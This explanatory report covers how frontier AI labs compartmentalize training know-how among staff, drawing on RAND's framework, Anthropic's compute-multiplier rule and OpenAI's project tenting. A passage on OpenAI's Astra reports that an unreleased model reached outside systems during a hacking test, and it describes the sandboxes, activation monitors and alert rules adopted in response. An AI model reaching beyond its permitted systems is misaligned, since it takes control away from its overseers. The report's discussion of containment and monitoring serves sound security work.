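# Compartmentalization and Need-to-Know Practices Inside Frontier AI Labs

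## What is being kept secret, and what need-to-know means

Compartmentalization means dividing sensitive information into separate parts and limiting access to each part to a listed group of people. Governments have long handled military and intelligence secrets this way. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), now apply versions of it to their own staff. They mainly want to protect the methods that let one company train a better model than a rival with the same chips.

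The most complete public treatment of the subject is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, a US research organization. It covers how outsiders and employees might steal a lab's methods and what the lab would have to do to stop them.

### How a lab makes a model

A large language model starts out as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the lab feeds the network an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, outlines the training stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and describes the pretraining score, called loss, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning,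 the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. At this stage it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant. The lab then runs the finished model on servers to answer users, a step called inference.

All of these points involve know-how. The best-known examples are public, and they suggest what a secret one might look like.

- **Before and during training:** the transformer, a network design from 2017. Earlier language models worked through a sentence one word after another. The transformer relates all the words to each other at once, so a lab can spread the work over many chips running in parallel.
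- **After pretraining:** reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the lab trains the main model to please the second one. Methods of this kind can bring a large jump in usefulness without the expense of full retraining.
- **At inference:** speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks the draft, which is quicker than having the large model write every word itself.

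Know-how about data also belongs on the list of secrets. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. The training runs were tiny by frontier standards and used only published material, so the split inside a lab may be quite different. Still, the result suggests that a lab's rules for filtering text may deserve as much protection as its network design.

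### Insights and weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, whether by raising performance, cutting cost or easing deployment. The term covers both ideas and working code, but not model weights, raw datasets or computing power. It also excludes what the whole field already knows, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation. Knowing what does not work also counts, which is reasonable because a rival who learns which expensive experiments failed can skip them.

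As these insights accumulated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year from better methods alone.

Weights are easier to confine than insights because they are a file, which a company can keep on a few servers and forbid staff to copy to laptops. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), recommends this at the second of its five security levels, and the rule removes whole categories of attack. No such rule is available for insights, which are spread across source code, design documents, chat threads, slides for executives and the memories of the people who worked them out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a model is a large file on a computer, while many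 of the key secrets would fit into a short conversation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in a public interview in March 2025, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights give him a working model the same day, while a stolen insight gives him nothing to run but can be used in every model he trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that if someone had obtained RLHF before its inventors published it, the advantage would have compounded with each new generation of models. That holds only for a thief who has chips, data and good engineers. Anyone else would have to sell the insight or use it to close some narrow gap.

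People dispute how far know-how can substitute for chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual test case. In their RAND paper, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a lab that came close to leading US models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget, thanks in part to better algorithms. Amodei, in the CFR interview, said this was not unusual, because costs were falling about fourfold a year for everyone and DeepSeek fit that trend. A footnote in the RAND paper gives him some support: DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good methods therefore let a lab do more with its chips, but it still needs a supply of them.

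Weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that wants to keep those methods secret also has to protect its weights.

### What makes an insight hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four characteristics that determine how easily an insight can be stolen: size, access, medium and observability. Size is how much information a thief has to take. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences, whereas a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs, each of whom could be hacked or bribed. Medium is where the insight is kept, which is usually in several places. A training recipe that exists as code, as a written document and in its developers' memories can be stolen through a network intrusion, taken as a file or revealed in conversation.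 Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knows that such a model is possible.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Scale can limit this, because many improvements do little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a design might save 10 percent on a small run and make a very large one four times as efficient. A thief with a modest cluster could test such a design, see almost no benefit, and drop it. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable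 before something better replaces it or another lab finds it independently, which can be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They cite the transformer, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. This is a judgment supported by an example rather than a measurement, and Google published the transformer, so nobody ever tested whether it would have stayed secret. The reasoning is still sound, because a technique that improves every training run is the most valuable kind and also the kind that the most engineers have to use. A company therefore cannot lock away a few of its most valuable insights and relax about the rest.

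### Need-to-know and compartments

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets information only if their work requires it, regardless of seniority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company that has found a recipe for training models with far less compute than its competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on data there, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix so she can decide what data to prioritize next. Without the rule, she messages a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves a copy to her laptop. Under need-to-know, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends back only a summary of how efficiency depends on the data mix.

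(The example is a kind one, since Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask for. Researchers often don't.)

In that exchange, a manager judged a single request. Access can instead be decided in advance with a compartment, which is a defined body of restricted information with its own list of people who may see it. In the RAND example, the training recipe has the codeword ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team works in a separate compartment, SUMMIT. To join the ALPINE list, a person must be formally admitted, or "read in".

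How many people need to know a secret depends on whether "the information" means the general idea or the details. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab truly need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea, but he gave no count to support this. The distinction is useful for a complicated pipeline, because a rival who learns only the general idea still has to work out the details, but it is nearly useless when the insight fits in one sentence and the general idea is itself the secret.

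Compartments are meant to limit what a single compromise reveals and to reduce the number of people who know everything. Under the first aim, whoever breaks into Dr. Chen's account should get SUMMIT's material and none of ALPINE's. A company can do well on the first aim and still do badly on the second. Suppose it divides its code into ten compartments, and most engineers can open only one. A stolen password then usually exposes a tenth of the code. But somebody has to combine the ten parts into one model, and if forty people do that work, each of them can leak all of it. These people are called integrators, and no arrangement of compartments entirely removes the need for them.

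### Who might steal an insight, and how

The RAND paper measures attackers on a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, taken from the 2024 report on weights. Each level describes the largest operation it includes.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
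| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
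| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top states, for their few highest priorities |

Up to OC3, outside attackers start with no access to the company. From OC4, they can also use state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of OC4 size a year. If Amodei's figure of $100 million for a few lines of code is close to right, one of those operations costs at most a tenth of what the code is worth.

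Insiders fall under OC3, which looks odd at first. A senior researcher acting alone has nothing like ten professionals and a million dollars. She does have legitimate access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put her beside the criminal gangs because defending well against either takes a comparable investment, even though the particular measures overlap only in part. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has planted is a harder problem, and they deal with it at the next level up. (For each capacity they propose a matching insight security level, ISL1 to ISL5, a cumulative set of protective measures.)

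They also catalog 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a single technique, and a real operation would combine several. Four of the categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks, human intelligence (such as bribery, extortion and seduction), surveillance and other ways into data or networks, physical intrusion, and compromise of suppliers. Thirty-eight of the 44 vectors come from the report on weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing someone out in conversation), external surveillance, internal surveillance, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals insights. Most of these work because a person can see an insight or say it aloud, whereas nobody can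 recite a model's weights.

### Whether to keep insights secret at all

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a framework for working out what it would take for a company to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker. They take no position on which insights a company should protect. They call it "highly contested" whether the world is better off when general improvements in AI spread widely or when a few companies control them.

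According to Situational Awareness, AI labs published everything until about two years before the essay appeared, and other developers built on what they read. Physicists argued over secrecy on the eve of the Second World War, when Niels Bohr insisted that it must never enter physics. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what a lab is doing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Yet Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information about this work. A lab can supply some of it without revealing its methods. For example, Kaplan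 published the curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which labs rarely share. It shows competitors how well the models predict text but very little about how Anthropic achieved that.

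## What frontier labs have reported doing since 2023

Labs have little reason to describe how they keep secrets from their own staff, because a good description would help anyone trying to get around the rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that companies can compete openly on safety research but have to do much of their security work quietly. Public knowledge of need-to-know practices inside the labs therefore comes from a handful of company documents, some remarks by executives, one criminal case and much anonymous testimony.

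None of these sources is as good as an audit. Company documents at least put the company on record, though often about what it plans to do. Executives who speak on the record know the facts but also care how those facts sound. Prosecutors describe an accused employee's alleged conduct in detail but mention the employer's controls only in passing. Anonymous employees are the most likely to contradict the official account, but each sees only part of the company and may have left on bad terms.

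Strict rules for model weights are poor evidence that a lab keeps its methods from its own staff. Much of what labs announce as security protects weights or stops a model under test from reaching the internet, and a lab could do both thoroughly while still letting every engineer read the training recipe. In their RAND framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a company to defend its weights at the fourth of the five levels and its insights only at the second, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

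### Anthropic's compute multipliers

The clearest statement by a named executive is still Amodei's from 2023. Patel asked him how Anthropic prevented leaks about its model architecture when competitors had been less successful. Amodei replied that the company had several architectural innovations that make training more efficient, which it calls compute multipliers because each has the same effect as owning more chips. Anthropic tells people about a multiplier only if they need to know about it. As a result, he said, very few people could leak all of the multipliers, though more could leak one.

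Amodei described this as the usual practice of intelligence services and resistance cells, and said that Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months. The comparison with resistance cells is slightly inexact, because Anthropic has to combine its multipliers in the same training run, while cells sabotaging different railway lines never have to merge their plans. The very few people who could leak everything are presumably those who combine the multipliers. He did not say how many such people or multipliers there were, because he thought that details could help an adversary.

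The rule applies to single techniques rather than to whole projects or teams. An engineer can be on the list for one multiplier and off the list for the next, even if both end up in the same model. This should work well for a technique that people can use without understanding it, such as a component they call from their own code, but badly for a change that alters everyone else's results, since colleagues will want to know why their numbers moved.

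Patel also asked whether knowing how to train a model was more like a blueprint, which a spy can carry away, or a craft. Amodei answered that it varied from secret to secret, and that limiting the number of people who know is the best protection either way. He guaranteed that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knows every secret has both a leaker and a spy. Anthropic was much smaller then (he compared its security with that of other 150-person companies), so he was arguing for habits the company would need later.

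Amodei practiced need-to-know before the company existed. He told Patel that years earlier he had written a document on why larger models trained on more data keep improving, and had shown it to only a few people. He showed some other documents to almost no one. He had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept his early work on nuclear chain reactions secret, and said the example had inspired him a little. What was then one researcher's private judgment about his own notes had become a company rule by 2023.

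Amodei said the practice had made leaks harder, but when Patel asked whether Anthropic could keep its weights from a state that made stealing them a top priority, he answered that the state would succeed. He also urged other labs to adopt it, although he acknowledged that leaks from competitors helped Anthropic in a narrow sense.

### The written commitment

A few weeks later, Anthropic (2023) included need-to-know in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous microbes, and placed its models at the time at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to operate and copy itself without human help.

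Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would restrict training techniques and hyperparameters to people who needed to know them. Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose for a training run, such as the size of the network and how strongly each batch of data adjusts it. The company said it wanted to avoid spreading dangerous models and empowering bad actors. It also committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, so on paper, failing to restrict access to this information could have stopped a training run.

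Anthropic wrote that it had started to classify its proprietary data, but that "full compartmentalization of code access remains a goal". This qualifies Amodei's claim in his August interview, where he described a limit on who knew about each multiplier. In September the company had not finished limiting who could open the code that would contain a multiplier, so an engineer who hadn't been told about a technique may still have been able to find it by reading the code. It makes sense that Anthropic restricted what it told people first, because that is much quicker than splitting up a codebase.

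The policy's appendix has a longer list of security measures, most of which protect the weights. At ASL-3, staff were to work with weights only through managed interfaces, without downloading them, and to know that the company monitored what they did. Some of the other measures would also protect methods. Anthropic promised to tie access to job roles, divide its systems so that a break-in at one point would not expose the rest, require more than one person for sensitive actions, and set up honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. These measures limit what an intruder or a rogue employee can reach, while only the separate clause on compartmentalization covers what ordinary employees may know about training.

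Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was to report to the board each quarter on how fully the company had carried out its promises and where it fell short. The board could use these reports to check compliance with the compartmentalization clause, but the public would learn the results only if Anthropic published them.

The clause is also evidence about 2023 in particular, because Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance. Anthropic's public revision history includes an entry dated October 15, 2024, on the safeguards then planned for ASL-3. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective March 31 of that year, divides safeguards into deployment standards and security standards. It also sets thresholds for models that could do AI research, such as one able to automate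 the work of an entry-level researcher. Such a model could help invent training methods and also use stolen ones, which gives the company another reason to care who knows its methods.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access that employees have. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, including information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the material to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

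A promise of "employee-like" access for evaluators is ambiguous at a company that limits what employees know. If the 2023 rule on compute multipliers still holds, an ordinary employee cannot see most multipliers, and neither can an evaluator with the same access. To assess how fast a lab's methods are improving, an evaluator may need more access than an ordinary employee has, and perhaps nearly as much as an integrator.

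When METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to state whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. These redactions keep information from competitors, but they don't show how many people inside Anthropic can see the same evidence.

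### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal secrecy became widely known in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had broadly tightened security. The report relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Other outlets retold the story, agreeing on the main points but differing on some details, and people often cite these retellings as if they were separate confirmations.

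OpenAI's central practice was "tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only team members who had been read in to a project could get information about it, whether through code, data or conversation. The best-known example is o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Chris McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only people cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office spaces. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting excluded even senior staff who were not on the project.

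A tent covers a whole project, which makes it larger than one of Anthropic's multipliers. Someone inside can presumably learn the method, the data and the results, while someone outside learns none of them. One person complained to the Financial Times that staff at first had access to either everything or nothing. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to read people into the particular things they needed while keeping them out of others. If so, OpenAI was moving from a few big tents toward something closer to what Amodei had described two years before. The change has a mixed effect on secrecy, since more people know something about a restricted project but fewer know all of it.

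OpenAI also reportedly added physical and network controls. It put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, which SiliconANGLE calls sensitive labs and McKay calls certain office areas. It kept some systems off the internet and put others under a "deny-by-default" rule, which blocks connections to anything outside the company unless someone has approved them in advance.

A fingerprint scanner can enforce need-to-know if the list of people allowed into the room is short, since a fingerprint is harder to share than a badge. The network rules make it harder to send a file out of the building, but they don't affect which employees can open it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes the offline rule as a way to keep model weights from leaking. The rule would also help protect methods stored as files on the same machines, but not employees' knowledge of those methods.

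City AM reported that OpenAI was now developing sensitive projects, including Strawberry, in isolated offline environments. The claim about Strawberry is doubtful because OpenAI had developed that model the year before. The other three accounts also describe OpenAI keeping some of its technology on offline machines, but they don't link Strawberry to them. Most likely, a retelling merged two separate measures.

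### What set off the changes

McKay reports that the tightening began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did not respond to the accusation.

Distillation is an odd motive for tenting, because someone who distills a model needs only its answers, which any customer can collect. Limiting what OpenAI's researchers knew would not have stopped DeepSeek from doing what OpenAI accused it of. Defenses against distillation are built into the product, such as detecting accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries. DeepSeek's release may still have changed minds inside OpenAI by showing that a rival with good methods could catch up quickly. If so, protecting methods was a sensible response, even though the accusation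 was about distillation.

OpenAI denied that a particular incident was behind the changes. "We're investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", a spokesperson told the Financial Times, in a statement that City AM reprinted. The statement addresses the company's general direction but does not confirm tenting, the scanners or the offline computers. The evidence for those measures is still the newspaper's unnamed sources.

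### One repository for most of the code

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that staff had been raising concerns about operational security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and in the workplace chat program Slack.

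For years the repository was partly protected because it was so dense and confusing that an intruder or a curious employee would have needed a long time to find anything worth taking. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so a company that relied on the mess to hide its secrets has lost that protection.

OpenAI's on-the-record response is the firmest official statement about its internal compartments. The company told reporters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not hold all of its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights. One of the anonymous sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

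The two accounts are reasonably consistent. A project like Strawberry could have had its own repository and member list while most other work stayed in the common repository. OpenAI would then have had real compartments for a few projects and nearly open access for the rest. It is unclear which work was separated and when, because OpenAI referred only to "much of" its most sensitive work and did not say when it moved the material. Some of the five sources may be describing access before the move, which OpenAI may have completed only recently.

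OpenAI's leaders seem to have thought they had more to do to secure internal systems. Two people said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an effort to do so. One person said that in August 2026 he moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure. If that single account is right, the commitment was large, but OpenAI was also working that month to contain its own models, and the engineers may have spent much of their time on that.

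On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the filing, he also used an AI tool that OpenAI provides to its employees to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. No court has yet tested these allegations, which concern travel plans and meetings and do not mention training methods. They point to a weakness that a list of cleared people would not reveal. If a company gives an AI assistant broad access to internal documents and lets all staff use it, employees can learn things they have no need to know, unless the assistant checks their permissions before each answer.

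In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its information rules, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

### Containing Astra

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another set of restrictions, which differ from tenting but are described in similar terms, such as isolation, permissions and monitoring. An unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during a test of its hacking ability, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Internal evaluations had also indicated that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber capability OpenAI rates as critical.

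SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI now requires any job that runs model-written code to use a stronger sandbox, a closed environment with few ways out. OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that breaking into one job does not open a path to the internet or to the company's other systems. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). When the software detects something unusual, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and the tools it used. A serious alert pages the security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI put the overhead at about 20 percent of the computing power used by the monitored work. It also paused some training for two weeks and held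 back its largest planned run.

These barriers restrict the model. They do not reduce the number of employees who know how OpenAI trained it, and the monitoring may increase that number, since whoever answers an alert has to understand what the model was doing. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explains in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the requirements vary with the level of risk, by which she means the risk from what the model might do.

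Containing models and protecting research insights still overlap somewhat. OpenAI tightened permissions across its research systems as part of the same work, and a permission that stops a model from reading a folder may also stop the engineer who started the model. A model with access to research code could also carry a training method out of the company, either on its own or because an attacker had taken control of it, and a sandbox blocks that route. Good containment therefore gives a lab's insights some protection against leaks through software, but it does not reduce the risk that an employee will reveal them in conversation.

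### DeepSeek, and what the industry recommends

According to The Decoder, the Chinese lab DeepSeek requires employees to hand in their passports and no longer lets them travel freely abroad. The same article reports that Chinese authorities have unofficially advised AI specialists to avoid the United States and allied countries unless a trip is essential.

Holding passports keeps people who know valuable things away from foreign recruiters and intelligence officers. It doesn't limit how many people know those things, so a company could do it without compartmentalizing anything. By RAND's standards it is still a severe measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list restrictions on researchers' travel and communication among the protections for the top two security levels, along with shielded facilities and government-style vetting. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek has adopted one of these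 severe measures, but that is little evidence of whether it has adopted the more basic ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices covers the ordinary security measures. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and it based the brief on what its members had published and on discussions with their security experts. The brief recommends "least privilege", which means giving each user and program only the access needed for its work. It also recommends splitting tasks so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system, requiring two or more administrators for critical actions, labeling sensitive information, and using software that logs what staff do and flags unusual behavior.

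Least privilege is the closest of these to need-to-know, but it limits what an account can access rather than what a person may know. An engineer with minimal permissions can still hear about a training method over lunch. Splitting tasks is less similar, because two administrators who must approve a transfer together may both know exactly what they are transferring. A company could follow the whole brief and still have no rule about who may discuss research with whom.

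The Forum presents its recommendations as a baseline for how firms currently approach security, but warns that they may not suit every firm. Its brief does not attribute any practice to a particular company, so a complete record would still need separate entries on Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at their lower levels. Formal data classification and insider-threat programs first appear at the third level, and they think labs could probably begin to put these in place now. Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had started on classification, so at least one lab had by then adopted part of what RAND would later recommend at that level.

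The table lists the reported measures and the strength of the evidence for each. "Staff" in the second column marks measures that limit what employees can know.

| Lab | Measure, and what it restricts | Date | Kind of source | What the source leaves undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Knowledge of each compute multiplier only for those who need it (staff) | August 2023 | Named executive | Number of multipliers and of people who know them all |
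| Anthropic | Need-to-know for training techniques and hyperparameters, promised before ASL-3 (staff) | September 2023 | Company document | How much of the code remained open to most engineers |
| Anthropic | Redaction of evidence in METR's assessment (outsiders) | November 2026 | Evaluator's published report | Which employees can see the same evidence |
| OpenAI | Tenting of projects such as o1 (staff) | 2024, reported July 2025 | Anonymous press sources, retold by other outlets | Number of tents, and who decides on admission |
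| OpenAI | Fingerprint scanners (staff and intruders); offline systems and deny-by-default connections (data leaving the company) | Reported July 2025 | Anonymous press sources, retold by other outlets | Which rooms and systems |
| OpenAI | Separate repositories for much of the most sensitive work (staff) | Reported November 2026 | Company statement to the press | When OpenAI separated them, and what it left in the main repository |
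| OpenAI | Internal AI tool that allegedly gave an engineer documents on executives' travel (a gap in staff restrictions) | October 2026 | Court filing | Whether the tool checked what he was entitled to see |
| OpenAI | Sandboxes, network limits and monitoring prompted partly by Astra (the model) | August 2026 | Company announcement | Whether the new permissions also narrowed what staff can read |
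| DeepSeek | Surrender of passports (staff travel) | Undated report | Press report without named sources | Whether the company divides its methods among staff |
| Frontier Model Forum members | Least privilege, labeling and monitoring of staff (mainly systems and weights) | Undated | Industry document | Which member does what |

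## Choosing what to restrict and drawing the compartments

A lab that wants to restrict access to its methods has to decide how to divide them into separate secrets. Public accounts of Anthropic's compute multipliers and OpenAI's tents contain little about how either company did this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe most of the parts of a compartment system but leave the number of compartments and their boundaries to each company, because the right choice depends on its research, structure and the thieves it expects. Their measures still imply that a company has to identify what it needs to hide before it can sensibly define compartments, and define a compartment before it can write the access list.

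### Listing and rating the insights

The work starts with an inventory. Each entry should be an insight rather than a file, since one insight usually exists in several forms. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular controls to particular types of insight. Each entry must record everywhere the insight can be found, including the people who know it. The inventory should also include expensive failures. Very few people should have the full inventory, because it would show a thief what to steal and where to find it.

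The company then rates each entry by the six characteristics from the RAND paper, which inform different design decisions. Size affects whether colleagues can share a summary without giving away the idea. Access sets the minimum number of people to clear, and medium determines which repositories, chat channels and rooms the compartment has to include. Observability and shelf life help the company judge when to end the restrictions, since guarding something customers can see or rivals have already surpassed achieves little. Transferability makes a leak more serious, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter boundaries for techniques that transfer unusually well or stay valuable unusually long.

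OpenAI's Astra model is a useful case to rate. In early September 2026, before Astra's release, the tech publication The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes its input through each layer in turn, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). Studies have found that looped transformers can match the performance of a standard design while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

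The idea can be stated in one sentence, and any lab that trains transformers could try it. The general technique was already public, so the secret was mostly that OpenAI had found it worth using in a frontier model. That fact was a poor candidate for long-term protection. Details such as how much of the network OpenAI looped and how it kept the model's written reasoning readable were better candidates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying the company would share more about the architecture later.

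From ISL3 upward, RAND's measures include a formal sensitivity label for each insight and its documents. The company chooses a label, such as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", based on the competitive harm and security risks that disclosure would cause. It then uses the label to help decide who may approve access, which compartment the insight goes into, and whether it needs special storage or logging.

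Labels rank secrets by seriousness, so if a lab used only labels, everyone cleared for "highly restricted" material could read all of its best methods. Compartments can prevent this by separating secrets from one another even when they are equally serious.

Some schemes also rank people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes five sensitivity levels for staff, based on their access to critical infrastructure and to the models that need the most protection. An employee at the lowest level goes through baseline checks and signs a standard nondisclosure agreement. For the top two levels, the company interviews the employee and their references, and the strictest obligations continue after the person leaves. These levels determine how thoroughly to vet and monitor someone, but a lab would still need compartment lists to determine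 which methods that person may learn.

### Choosing the attacker

A company can choose which attackers to defend each insight against. It might assign ISL2 to a technique for serving models faster if it will be obsolete in three months, and ISL3 or higher to the main training recipe.

RAND places insiders at the third operational capacity, so a company worried about its own staff needs ISL3. The informal need-to-know rules of ISL2 are meant to protect against lone professional hackers and opportunists, which may surprise a company that adopted need-to-know mainly to stop leakers.

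A lab that wants to defend against intelligence services has to decide to do so years ahead, because secure buildings and vetting programs take that long to set up. The task force that Thiergart and colleagues belong to wants labs to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A lab with that goal has to decide which attackers to defend against well before it knows which insights it will have to protect.

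### Where to put the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples of boundaries a company might maintain. It could separate new architectures from methods of processing training data, research prototypes from production systems, existing capabilities from future research directions, or general improvements from those specific to dangerous capabilities. A company can combine several of these boundaries, and the choice depends largely on who has to work with whom.

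Dividing by technique, as Anthropic did with its multipliers, keeps each access list as short as the work allows. This works best for self-contained techniques. If a technique runs through the whole codebase, the boundary would cut across nearly every team's files.

Dividing by stage of training is easier to administer because a lab already has separate teams for data, pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, each with a leader who can decide on access. But the stages depend on each other. The best data mix depends on the training recipe and vice versa, so people will constantly have questions for other teams. Everyone working on a stage can also see all of its secrets, including those they never use.

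A lab can divide a stage further. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in models, suggests giving different data filters to different teams. One team might detect spam while another looks for steganography (messages hidden in innocent-looking material). An insider on either team would then not understand the complete pipeline, which would make it harder to steal the pipeline or slip poisoned data through it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that compartmentalization has downsides. It also calls the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped", and the case for any of these boundaries rests more on reasoning than on trials.

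A technique crosses the boundary between research and production as it matures. While it is still an untested idea, few people need to know about it, so keeping it in a small research compartment disrupts little work, and all of its useful life as a secret may still be ahead. Once it works, the engineers who run it at full scale need access too, so the lab has to widen the compartment just when it has learned that the secret is valuable. This boundary therefore protects a lab's plans and prototypes much better than the methods in its current models.

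For most labs, the sensible design is probably a compartment for each stage, with a few smaller ones inside for techniques that are both compact and widely useful. Most material could be sorted by stage with little dispute. The smaller compartments would take more effort to run, so labs should reserve them for secrets that could leak in a conversation.

### Too wide and too narrow

A compartment is too wide when most of its members don't need most of its contents. OpenAI's main code repository was reportedly close to this. The company's early all-or-nothing tents could have the same problem, because someone who needed one result from a project had to be given access to all of it.

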